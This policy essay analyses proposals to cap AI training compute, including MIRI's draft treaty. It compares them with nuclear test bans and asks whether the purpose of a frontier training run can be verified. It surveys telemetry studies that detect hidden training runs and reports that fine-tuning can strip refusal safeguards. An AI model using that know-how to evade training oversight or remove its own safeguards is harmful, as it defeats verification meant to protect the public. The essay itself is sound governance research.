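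The most detailed proposal for a ban on AI training above a fixed amount of compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers expect that superintelligent AI built with present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. An earlier version for the general public, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

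Both versions use the same limits.

| Training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens (6 × 10²¹) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before starting, then monitoring | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (8.4 × 10²²) |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10²⁴) |
| Post-training over 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Extensive retraining of an existing large model |

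The larger of the two worked examples exceeds the ceiling more than sixfold, but it is not an extreme case. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, or twenty times the proposed limit. The drafters, who call their numbers best guesses, put the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, partly because better algorithms keep making models more capable for the same compute. They would rather limit what models can do, but say nobody can confidently predict that before training.

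The lower limit, 10²² FLOP, is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach it, so nobody is likely to exceed it by accident.

The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. People could go on using them, and many have published parameters, so no government could recall them. Without this limit, someone could take a model already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and keep improving it. The draft therefore counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. If the 70-billion-parameter model already existed, its owner could train it on about 240 billion more tokens, less than 2 per cent of the original amount, before reaching the limit of 10²³ FLOP. The training article applies this limit to each run, with no stated rule for adding up successive runs on one model. But runs of nearly that size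 would still need approval, and inspectors could refuse the second or third.

### What a developer would have to show

The developer of the 7-billion-parameter model would have to submit all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only techniques from an approved list. During training, the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

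The public version is looser. Its Article IV would send the report to an international agency, whose silence for 30 days would count as approval unless it asked for more time. In both versions, governments also promise not to conduct oversized runs themselves. Neither version's training article exempts armed forces or intelligence agencies.

All of these limits apply whatever the developer's purpose. The draft goes further, because under its definitions unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar rule, which treated every explosion at a weapon test site as a weapon test.

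Under this assumption, a group of hospitals that secretly trained an oversized model to find new drugs would be in the same legal position as a laboratory actually trying to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities. The drafters accept treating the two cases alike because they think a developer could produce superintelligence without meaning to, and good intentions would not protect anyone if that happened.

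### The exceptions

The training article still lets the agreement's officials approve exceptions for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities" that the head of the technical body considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or make approval the default for runs in the monitored band.

The two versions differ over who grants exceptions. The public version requires a two-thirds majority of a 15-seat executive council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. If every member voted, ten votes would be enough, so neither the United States nor China could block an exception alone. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exceptions, but either country can veto them.

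These exceptions make the rule depend on purpose again. A company would be refused permission to train the 70-billion-parameter model as a general assistant, but it might get permission to train the same model, with the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as medical technology. The vote in the public version resembles Iran's 1996 proposal to approve peaceful explosions by a large majority, whereas the CTBT lets a single country veto them.

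The drafters can reasonably argue that a model that steers a car learns from camera images and driving records, and may never acquire the general abilities that worry them. MIRI's summary describes the exceptions as covering specialised runs for "narrow" purposes. If the exception depended on narrowness, inspectors with the code and data could check the run itself for it, without having to trust anyone's intentions.

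But that defence works better for driving than for medicine. A model that finds tumours in scans can be narrow, but one that reads medical journals and advises doctors needs broad training in language and reasoning. The article does not limit exceptions to narrow models, and "other activities" could cover almost anything. Officials would therefore still receive requests to train general models described as civilian, and their ability to judge those requests depends on how much outsiders can observe of a training run's purpose.

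### Laws that exempt military uses

No government has adopted a ceiling like MIRI's. The first laws to use compute thresholds imposed duties on developers instead. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the American government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules based on computing power and rules based on purpose. Its compute threshold applies to general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If training one took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and puts it in a class that carries extra duties. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.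 The provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not belong in this class, but it has to argue from the model's characteristics, so saying that the model is for schools would not be enough.

Neither worked example reaches this threshold. The larger one, which MIRI's draft would ban outright, uses over a third less computing power than the European threshold and a sixteenth of the old American one.

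The Act also has a rule that depends entirely on purpose. As adopted, its Article 2 excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government or a private company. Suppose a company sells one large model to a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry. The hospital's diagnostic software has to comply with the Act, while the ministry's targeting software does not, even if both run on the same model. The company still has its duties as the model's provider, because it also sells the model for civilian use. If it trained a model for the ministry alone, it would be less clear whether those duties applied, since the exclusion refers to "AI systems" and the compute threshold to "models".

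If the ministry later lends its software to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the word "exclusively" brings that use under the Act. The Act can therefore begin to apply when the software's purpose changes, at least if somebody notices the change.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, excluded more from its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It has no compute threshold.

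Because the European texts regulate civilian AI and exclude military AI, they give a developer a reason to call a civilian project military. An exception for peaceful nuclear explosions gave governments the opposite incentive, to call a weapon test peaceful. The incentive to claim a military purpose is probably weak for a company that wants to sell its model widely, because it needs civilian customers. It is stronger for a government laboratory that doesn't need to sell anything.

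The exclusions mostly reflect the limits of what each organisation may regulate, so they don't show that European lawmakers thought they could reliably tell military AI from civilian AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its work. A law about consumer safety or human rights can leave out the armed forces and still protect people in the rest of their lives, but a limit meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous model has to cover the armed forces too, because the model would be just as dangerous in a military data centre.

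### Who has made the nuclear-test comparison

Many people have compared AI with nuclear technology, but few have compared training runs with nuclear tests. Nobody appears to have used the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions to argue for limiting AI training whatever its purpose.

The best evidence for this is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works discuss the IAEA, the NPT, agreements on missiles and warheads, and the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The review does not mention a test ban or a peaceful explosion. The search covered only works in English, and Hatz's example search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about testing, so it could have missed relevant works. Still, a popular comparison would probably have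 appeared in the 43 works.

One of the 43, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), does deal with testing. Baker examines how governments checked compliance with three groups of nuclear agreements, one of which consists of four test-ban treaties, including the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. Baker finds that the strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, and concludes that governments could make rules for large training runs about as easy to verify as nuclear agreements if they prepared well. Baker uses the test bans as evidence about detection and inspection, and the argument does not depend on whether a ban should ignore purpose.

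Scher and colleagues at MIRI come closest to comparing limits on AI training with the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. To support their proposed ceiling on training, they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which they say somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads. They also argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did prevent such disputes, but it led to years of argument over how to measure the yield of explosions.

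The 1974 treaty is also an odd precedent for a rule that ignores purpose, because it covered only weapon tests. The commentary on MIRI's training article mentions neither the 1976 treaty that extended the limit to civilian explosions nor the CTBT. The omission is understandable, since the drafters wanted an example of governments agreeing on a number. They say their precedents show that such measures are politically and practically feasible, not that they will work for AI. Scher (2025) made similarly modest use of American and Soviet limits on "certain kinds of testing" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper appeared.

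Other advocates of a compute limit have used different precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Miotti and Wasil, took principles from the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons.

Opponents of a pause have also cited nuclear testing. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a country can hardly test a nuclear weapon unnoticed, whereas a frontier training run may look like ordinary data-centre activity. The smallest nuclear tests are harder to detect than this implies, as the dispute over Lop Nur shows, but the contrast holds for larger explosions, which shake the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no such signal, so MIRI's draft would have governments track the chips.

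A more general objection is that the two technologies are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues this because AI is a general-purpose technology. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues more specifically that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. Such a line exists for power stations, where inspectors can measure whether the fuel is suitable for weapons, but not for nuclear explosives. If AI lacks one too, the peaceful explosion is a closer comparison than the power station.

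## Can the purpose of a frontier training run be told?

Officials applying the exceptions in MIRI's draft treaty would have to judge what a proposed run was for. Purposes could be "indistinguishable" because they share a model, because they share know-how, because outsiders have a limited view, or because intentions may change. How well officials could judge a run's purpose depends on which of these problems they face, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 differs a good deal among them.

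### One model for civilian and military users

Developers train general models on text about almost every subject they can find. Predicting the next line of an engine manual takes some knowledge of engines, and doing the same for a contract takes some knowledge of law. Training adjusts the same parameters for both, so the result is one model with many abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that large-scale pre-training gives models abilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that post-training draws these out in a form people can use.

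Armies want many of the same abilities from AI as businesses do. A supply officer plans deliveries, writes reports and corrects spreadsheets, much like a manager at a supermarket chain. The Pentagon has therefore turned to the companies that sell general models to everybody else. In July 2025 it hired four leading American developers, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to help it use AI in national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

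Just over a year later, the Pentagon added special versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, an internal platform that already offered Google's Gemini. About 3 million military and civilian workers were to have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. The versions are called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. Anthropic's Claude was already in use for classified work.

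Some military users can use AI systems without a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites AI developers' security analyses indicating that government-linked hacking groups use AI systems to study disclosed software flaws and write code for hacking tools.

A commercial model still needs some work before an army can rely on it, just as a bare nuclear device needs fuzing and a delivery system. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it, and then only for unclassified work. The companies may also have adjusted the military versions, so their parameters may differ from those of the civilian products, but nobody had to repeat the frontier training run to make them.

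Civilian and military users can use the same general model for office work, programming and analysis. This is less true of specialised military tasks such as missile guidance, which requires processing sensor readings in milliseconds on a small computer. A large language model is poorly suited to that.

### Whether civilian training builds military ability

Hacking is the best-documented test of whether ability carries over from commercial to military use, because companies have a strong commercial reason to train models to program, and governments have a military interest in breaking into networks. The two skills overlap because a model looking for a flaw that an attacker could exploit has to work out what a program does with input its author did not expect, much as a programmer does when looking for an ordinary bug.

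In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to and given access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

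According to a news article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is good evidence that civilian training can build military ability. The model may still have encountered the subject, since broad pre-training data normally includes a lot of writing about software flaws.

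Other evidence suggests that ability does not always carry over. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compares related models before and after extra training in programming. After the training, some did clearly better in hacking contests and others substantially worse. The result depended on whether the extra data taught the kind of reasoning that security problems require.

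Before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from training, because anyone would be able to download the finished model. To measure the effect, it also trained a version with that material left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

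The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But even with the cuts, the new model gained about 48 points over K3, or five-sixths of the gain of about 57 points it made without them.

This does not show that filtering data fails, because Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch. According to the company's Kimi blog, it is Kimi K3 with much more post-training on tasks from "hundreds of downstream domains". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also describes the two models as having the same base. Filtering the data for the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned about attacks.

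The scores also do not prove that practice in ordinary programming took the model from 33 to 81 per cent, because the remaining data may still have included related work, such as finding flaws in order to repair them. But the case shows how hard it can be to keep the two abilities apart. Moonshot wanted a model that was better at programming and tried to limit its skill at attacks, yet the result was still far better at attacks than the previous model.

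A developer's engineers also learn from a run. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reworked its training software, the scheduling of practice tasks and the isolated computers on which the model attempts them. Engineers could use most of this work to train a model for an intelligence agency if they had the agency's data. Filtering a run's training data doesn't stop engineers from learning these things.

### Removing a subject from the data

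Researchers have tested filtering more cleanly on small models, which they can train from scratch with and without a given subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of the biology most relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. In a gentler version, a small language model checked some of the documents flagged this way and restored the harmless ones.

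The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. However, they could still reason with the missing facts if somebody supplied them along with a question, as a search tool might.

Rathi and Radford tried a harder separation, removing medicine while keeping biology, with medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering out individual words and phrases worked better than discarding whole documents. With word and phrase filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the compute. With whole documents discarded, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did little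 better than guessing on two sets of medical examination questions, but they showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

Other studies found more damage to neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) filtered all biology out of the training data. Even with weak filtering, the model performed in related fields such as medicine and chemistry as if it had been trained with 7 per cent less compute. *DETER* (2026) instead pushed a model away from medical knowledge during training, which also weakened its knowledge of biology. Applying the push only to medical words reduced this damage but made the medical knowledge easier to restore afterwards.

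The results differ partly because the researchers removed different things. Text about making a virus more dangerous is a small part of biology, and a model trained without it can still help a student. Biology as a whole is hard to remove without affecting what the model knows about medicine. Hacking may be even harder to isolate, because much of the skill is understanding ordinary code.

These models were also small. O'Brien and colleagues used about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) = 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train each one, roughly a thousandth of what was used to train GPT-4. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model was smaller than O'Brien's.

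Some developers already filter the data for models they release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on attacks. The developers judged the model's offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded" based on 50 hacking challenges set by an outside company. It is unclear from this result how much ability the filtering removed, because the model might have scored about the same without the filtering.

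Filtering can therefore make one run measurably less useful than another for a particular military purpose, especially one that depends on specialised facts, but it cannot make a general model useless to an army. A military headquarters mostly wants an assistant to read, write, plan and program, and a developer that removed those abilities would have nothing left to sell to civilians.

### What outsiders can measure

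Training and ordinary use put different demands on a chip, because only training updates the parameters. The update depends mostly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. In large runs, the current also follows a slower cycle of about a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results.

Several groups have tried to recognise training from these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that power a chip, so they did not have to rely on the chip's own readings.

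*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the software no examples of training. The software learned only the patterns of the work that an operator had declared, such as generating text for customers, and flagged anything different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single power meter for a whole data centre would be enough.

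| Study | What it measured | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Nine types of chip | 98.2 per cent accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one chip | 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97 per cent accuracy in telling training, ordinary model use and non-AI work apart |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one chip | One small model, over 23.4 hours of recordings | Flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of undeclared training |
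| Kimpson and colleagues | Power drawn by a data centre | Simulated data | Detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with 1 per cent false alarms |

These are good results for such a young field, but even a low error rate produces many errors in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them at any moment. An inspector would do better to look for thousands of flagged chips working together for weeks, as they do in frontier training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that data centres cause, reports that training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months, while the power used to serve customers varies with their requests.

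The whole-building method has had only a limited test, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. They also point out that their meter detects a regular cycle, not training itself. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set it off.

A chip count shows the maximum size of a training run, but not whether the chips were used to train one large model or a hundred small ones. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, enough to pass the European threshold if they were all used for one model.

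Network traffic could help with that. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results at every step, so the traffic shows which of them are working on the same job. The amount they exchange depends partly on the model's size. Kimpson and colleagues mention this traffic as possible evidence, but warn that monitoring it means trusting equipment the operator controls.

All of this helps with recognising training and estimating its size, but is very little help in working out why somebody is training. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model to tutor schoolchildren, and an intelligence agency trains one of the same design to sort intercepted messages. If both use the same chips and the same number of tokens, they carry out nearly the same arithmetic in the same order, and a power meter does not record the text that distinguishes them.

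None of the four studies tried to distinguish civilian training runs from military ones. Rahman and Tajdari chose their readings partly because the readings reveal nothing about the model's parameters or training data. That makes the method easier for a company with trade secrets to accept, but it also prevents the method from identifying a run's purpose.

Outsiders may be able to learn a little more about what kind of model is being trained. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited researchers to classify 3,430 labelled deep-learning jobs using about a minute of chip readings from each. Models for different kinds of data often have different designs, and a design can affect how a chip uses memory and power. Recognising a design for molecular data would give an outsider a useful clue about the model's subject, but not reveal whether the customer was a hospital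 or a weapons laboratory.

### What inspectors could add

Inspectors could learn much more if the developer let them see its code, data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most proposals would give them less access. Under one that Belfield describes, auditors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use, although Belfield also expects independent experts to test models during training.

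Inspectors would learn most about a run's subject from its data. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens, but software can search the data with relatively little compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, and the part that used a language model took less than 1 per cent of the compute they spent on training. Inspectors could use similar software to estimate how much of a dataset concerned viruses, military equipment or software attacks.

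The training code shows what the developer rewards. In post-training, a model often practises tasks that a computer can mark, and the marking program has to define what counts as success. If that program gives points for taking control of another computer, the developer is training the model to attack. But a security company might train a model this way to find its customers' weaknesses before criminals do.

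Checkpoints let inspectors test what the model can do, however its developer describes it. Inspectors could, for example, ask it to find software flaws and compare its score with last month's. A weak score would not prove that the model can't be used for the task, because a model that lacks some knowledge may do much better once a user connects it to a search tool.

With all three kinds of access, inspectors could check a claim about what a run contains. If a developer said it was training only on protein sequences, inspectors could look for anything else in the data and confirm that the finished model could not hold a conversation. They could also check that a developer had removed a dangerous subject from the data. Observers under the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions could check much less, because the treaty kept them from seeing inside the canister.

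But inspectors could not confirm that a general assistant was meant for schools. They would expect its data to include military history, chemistry and computer code, because a good assistant needs to know about all of them. They would find much the same data in an assistant meant for officers. Inspectors can use their access to learn what the model can do, but a general model's abilities are compatible with almost any purpose.

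Developers would also have reasons to refuse inspections. Baker expects chip users to worry that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs, and calls for inspection methods that protect privacy. The conflict is sharpest for military models, because the files that would best reveal their purpose, such as intelligence reports or recordings from weapons' sensors, are the ones a government would least want foreigners to see.

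### Uses that change after training

A developer may state its purpose honestly, but training produces a file that the developer can copy and alter for years. The simplest change needs no further training. An assistant that summarises insurance claims can summarise intelligence reports if it is given new instructions and different data.

Further training after pre-training can substantially change what a model can do. Moonshot's released version of K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many exploit tasks as K3, although both came from the same pre-training. An inspector who had tested K3 and approved it, correctly, as a moderate hacking risk would have badly underestimated what its developer could soon make from it.

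Safeguards that a developer adds after pre-training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, are a weak barrier to changing its use. According to O'Brien and colleagues, such methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training meant to undo them. In their experiments, filtering the pre-training data withstood up to 10,000 steps. So a developer can make some changes of use harder if it decides to before pre-training begins.

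A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can also refuse particular uses. Anthropic tried this with the American military and would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By June 2026, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the replacement was nearly complete.

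Anthropic's intentions mattered, since the Pentagon worked hard to get around them, but they governed only Anthropic's model. The Pentagon could turn to three other companies with general models, none of which had to start a new frontier training run to serve it. Developers have even less control over open models once people have downloaded them.

Often a company has no settled purpose for a large training run. When the run begins, the company may expect to sell the model to schools, banks, software firms and governments without knowing which of them will buy it or what they will do with it. Its staff may disagree about military work. India's purpose may have been just as unsettled when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. If an official asked what the run was for, the company could honestly answer "many things", which would not help the official apply a rule based on purpose.

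### Narrow models and open military versions

For many other AI models, an inspector who saw the training data would recognise the subject within minutes, as with the driving models in MIRI's exceptions. A weather model learns from decades of measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and it produces a forecast. A protein model learns from amino acid sequences and the shapes that proteins fold into. Giving either model different instructions would not turn it into an assistant that writes software, because it has never learned to.

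For such models, it is possible to tell what a run is for. A government could allow large runs on weather data and check that the developer used no other data.

However, a narrow model may still have military uses. Air forces need weather forecasts, and a model that recognises pedestrians and lorries on a road could help an unmanned military vehicle do the same. A protein model can help design a medicine or, in principle, a toxin. The training data show what subject a model covers, which rules out most other uses, but not who will use it. A driving or protein model can also become harder to distinguish from a general one if a developer adds language training so that users can ask it questions in ordinary English.

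Some military training is just as easy to recognise. The Pentagon calls ChatGPT Mil a military product, and officials told Vincent about early use of frontier models tuned for the armed forces. If a developer trains a model further on targeting reports or military procedures, an inspector with access could hardly mistake the purpose. But this further training usually happens late and needs far less compute than the original run. An inspector could identify the military version without learning anything about the purpose of the original run, which probably had no single purpose.

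The answers therefore depend on both the meaning of "indistinguishable" and the kind of model.

| Question | General frontier model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Can civilians and armed forces use the same model? | Yes, and they already use the same model families | Sometimes, but only for tasks within its subject |
| Does civilian training build military ability? | Often, as with programming and hacking, though filtering can remove some specialised knowledge | Mainly within its subject, though the engineers gain wider experience |
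| Can an outsider see the purpose? | No, although outsiders can often detect training and estimate its size | Not reliably, although the model's design may hint at its subject |
| Can inspectors confirm the purpose and expect it to last? | They can check the data and test the model's abilities, but its use can change at any time | They can confirm the subject, which is hard to change, but not who will use the model |

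## How far the nuclear precedent reaches

Judging the purpose of a general frontier training run would be about as hard as judging the purpose of a nuclear explosion. In 1996 governments stopped trying to tell peaceful explosions from military ones and agreed to ban them all. But many technologies have military and civilian uses that look alike, and governments have seldom responded by banning both. The strength of the nuclear precedent therefore depends on what else nuclear explosions and AI training have in common.

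### Two obstacles to an agreement

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe ask in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* why governments can limit some weapons by treaty and not others. They start from the dilemma that each party needs enough information to catch the others cheating, but the inspectors who collect it may also learn things that would help their own country in a war.

How much monitoring a treaty needs depends on distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Distinguishability is high when the military version differs from the civilian one in appearance, development and location, and when converting the civilian version takes a long time. When distinguishability is low, a country can openly carry on a forbidden project under a civilian label, so other countries have to look more closely.

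How much the monitoring reveals depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. An inspector at a uranium plant learns mainly about uranium, but one who searches a factory for armed drones also sees how its engineers build ordinary ones and how many drones it could produce in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe grouped 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution. Five of these changed groups over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

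| Military and civilian uses | Technology with few uses | Technology used very widely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970) | Inspections would give a lot away, but treaties need few of them (16, including warships and aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Treaties need close inspection, and governments can tolerate it (6, including nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", where treaties need close inspection and governments refuse it (5, including cyber weapons and modern drones) |

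By their own assessment, 23 of the episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Long-range rockets are especially good evidence because they always had few uses, and only the ease of telling missiles from space rockets changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved by then, but an American intelligence estimate of 1971 attributed the clearer distinction to changes in the rockets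 themselves.

Arms control for spacecraft, by contrast, became harder as peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, American analysts could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit has no inspection system. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies both relied on satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to verify this. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

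The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than the overall score suggests. One of its five episodes is motor vehicles, for which Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement and no attempt at one. They count this as strong support, but governments may never have wanted to limit motor vehicles. Another episode, biotechnology, produced the Biological Weapons Convention, although that treaty has no inspectors. The three remaining failures, on anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and drones, are a good reason to expect difficulty, but they don't show that agreement is impossible.

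### Where explosions and AI belong

Under nuclear technology, Vaynman and Volpe classify the production of uranium and plutonium but not peaceful nuclear explosions. By their criteria, peaceful explosives belong with technologies that have few uses and whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart. The same laboratories designed peaceful explosives and weapons, both worked in the same way, and hardly anyone used the explosives for civilian work. For such technologies, the theory predicts that governments would accept close inspection of a narrow range of activities.

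Vaynman and Volpe expect inspections of a little-used technology to pose little security risk because they expose nothing about the rest of a country's forces. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions fits this only in part. It admitted foreign observers to large explosions but kept them from seeing inside the canister that held the explosive. The secret information was all in the explosive, but that information was extremely valuable and was what the inspector needed to see.

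Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that any sign of a military purpose would be deep in a system's code, and that governments would refuse to open the code because so many of their other systems depend on similar software. In an appendix, they also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used and as hard to separate into military and civilian uses. They left both out of the main data because neither is a weapon and because, in their view, governments had never seriously considered limiting them by treaty. Their forecast for AI is therefore an extrapolation from other technologies.

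It also concerns AI in general, whereas a treaty could cover only frontier training. A vast number of people use AI models, but only a few companies train the most capable ones, at great expense and at a few sites. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by cost and range of use, so a frontier training run is less integrated than the model it produces. Inspecting training runs might be tolerable if developers trained their models at sites used for little else.

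*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone who measures the cluster's training runs may also learn how quickly the host country can assemble computing power and which buildings its spies depend on.

### What a purpose-blind rule changes

A rule that ignores purpose still requires inspectors to tell permitted acts from forbidden ones, and whether that is easier than judging purpose depends on the act. The test ban made inspectors' task easier because distant instruments can generally detect a nuclear explosion, whereas even an observer beside the shaft could not tell whether its purpose was peaceful.

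A ceiling on training compute would also be easier to verify than a limit based on purpose, because inspectors would only have to judge a run's size. They could often recognise an oversized run, but they would need equipment inside the data centre or records from it.

The rule would therefore move AI out of the dead zone and into the group with warships and aircraft, where observers can recognise what is forbidden but close inspection reveals a lot of other sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe rate the prospects for agreements in this group as modest, but governments have reached many of them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, since heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to disguise. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but restricted when and where they could take place. An agreement on AI training would need similar restrictions,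 and training has no feature as conspicuous as a battleship's guns.

Developers might be able to supply a substitute. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, draws on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Under a ceiling on training size, a chip that could report the size of a job without revealing its content would serve this purpose.

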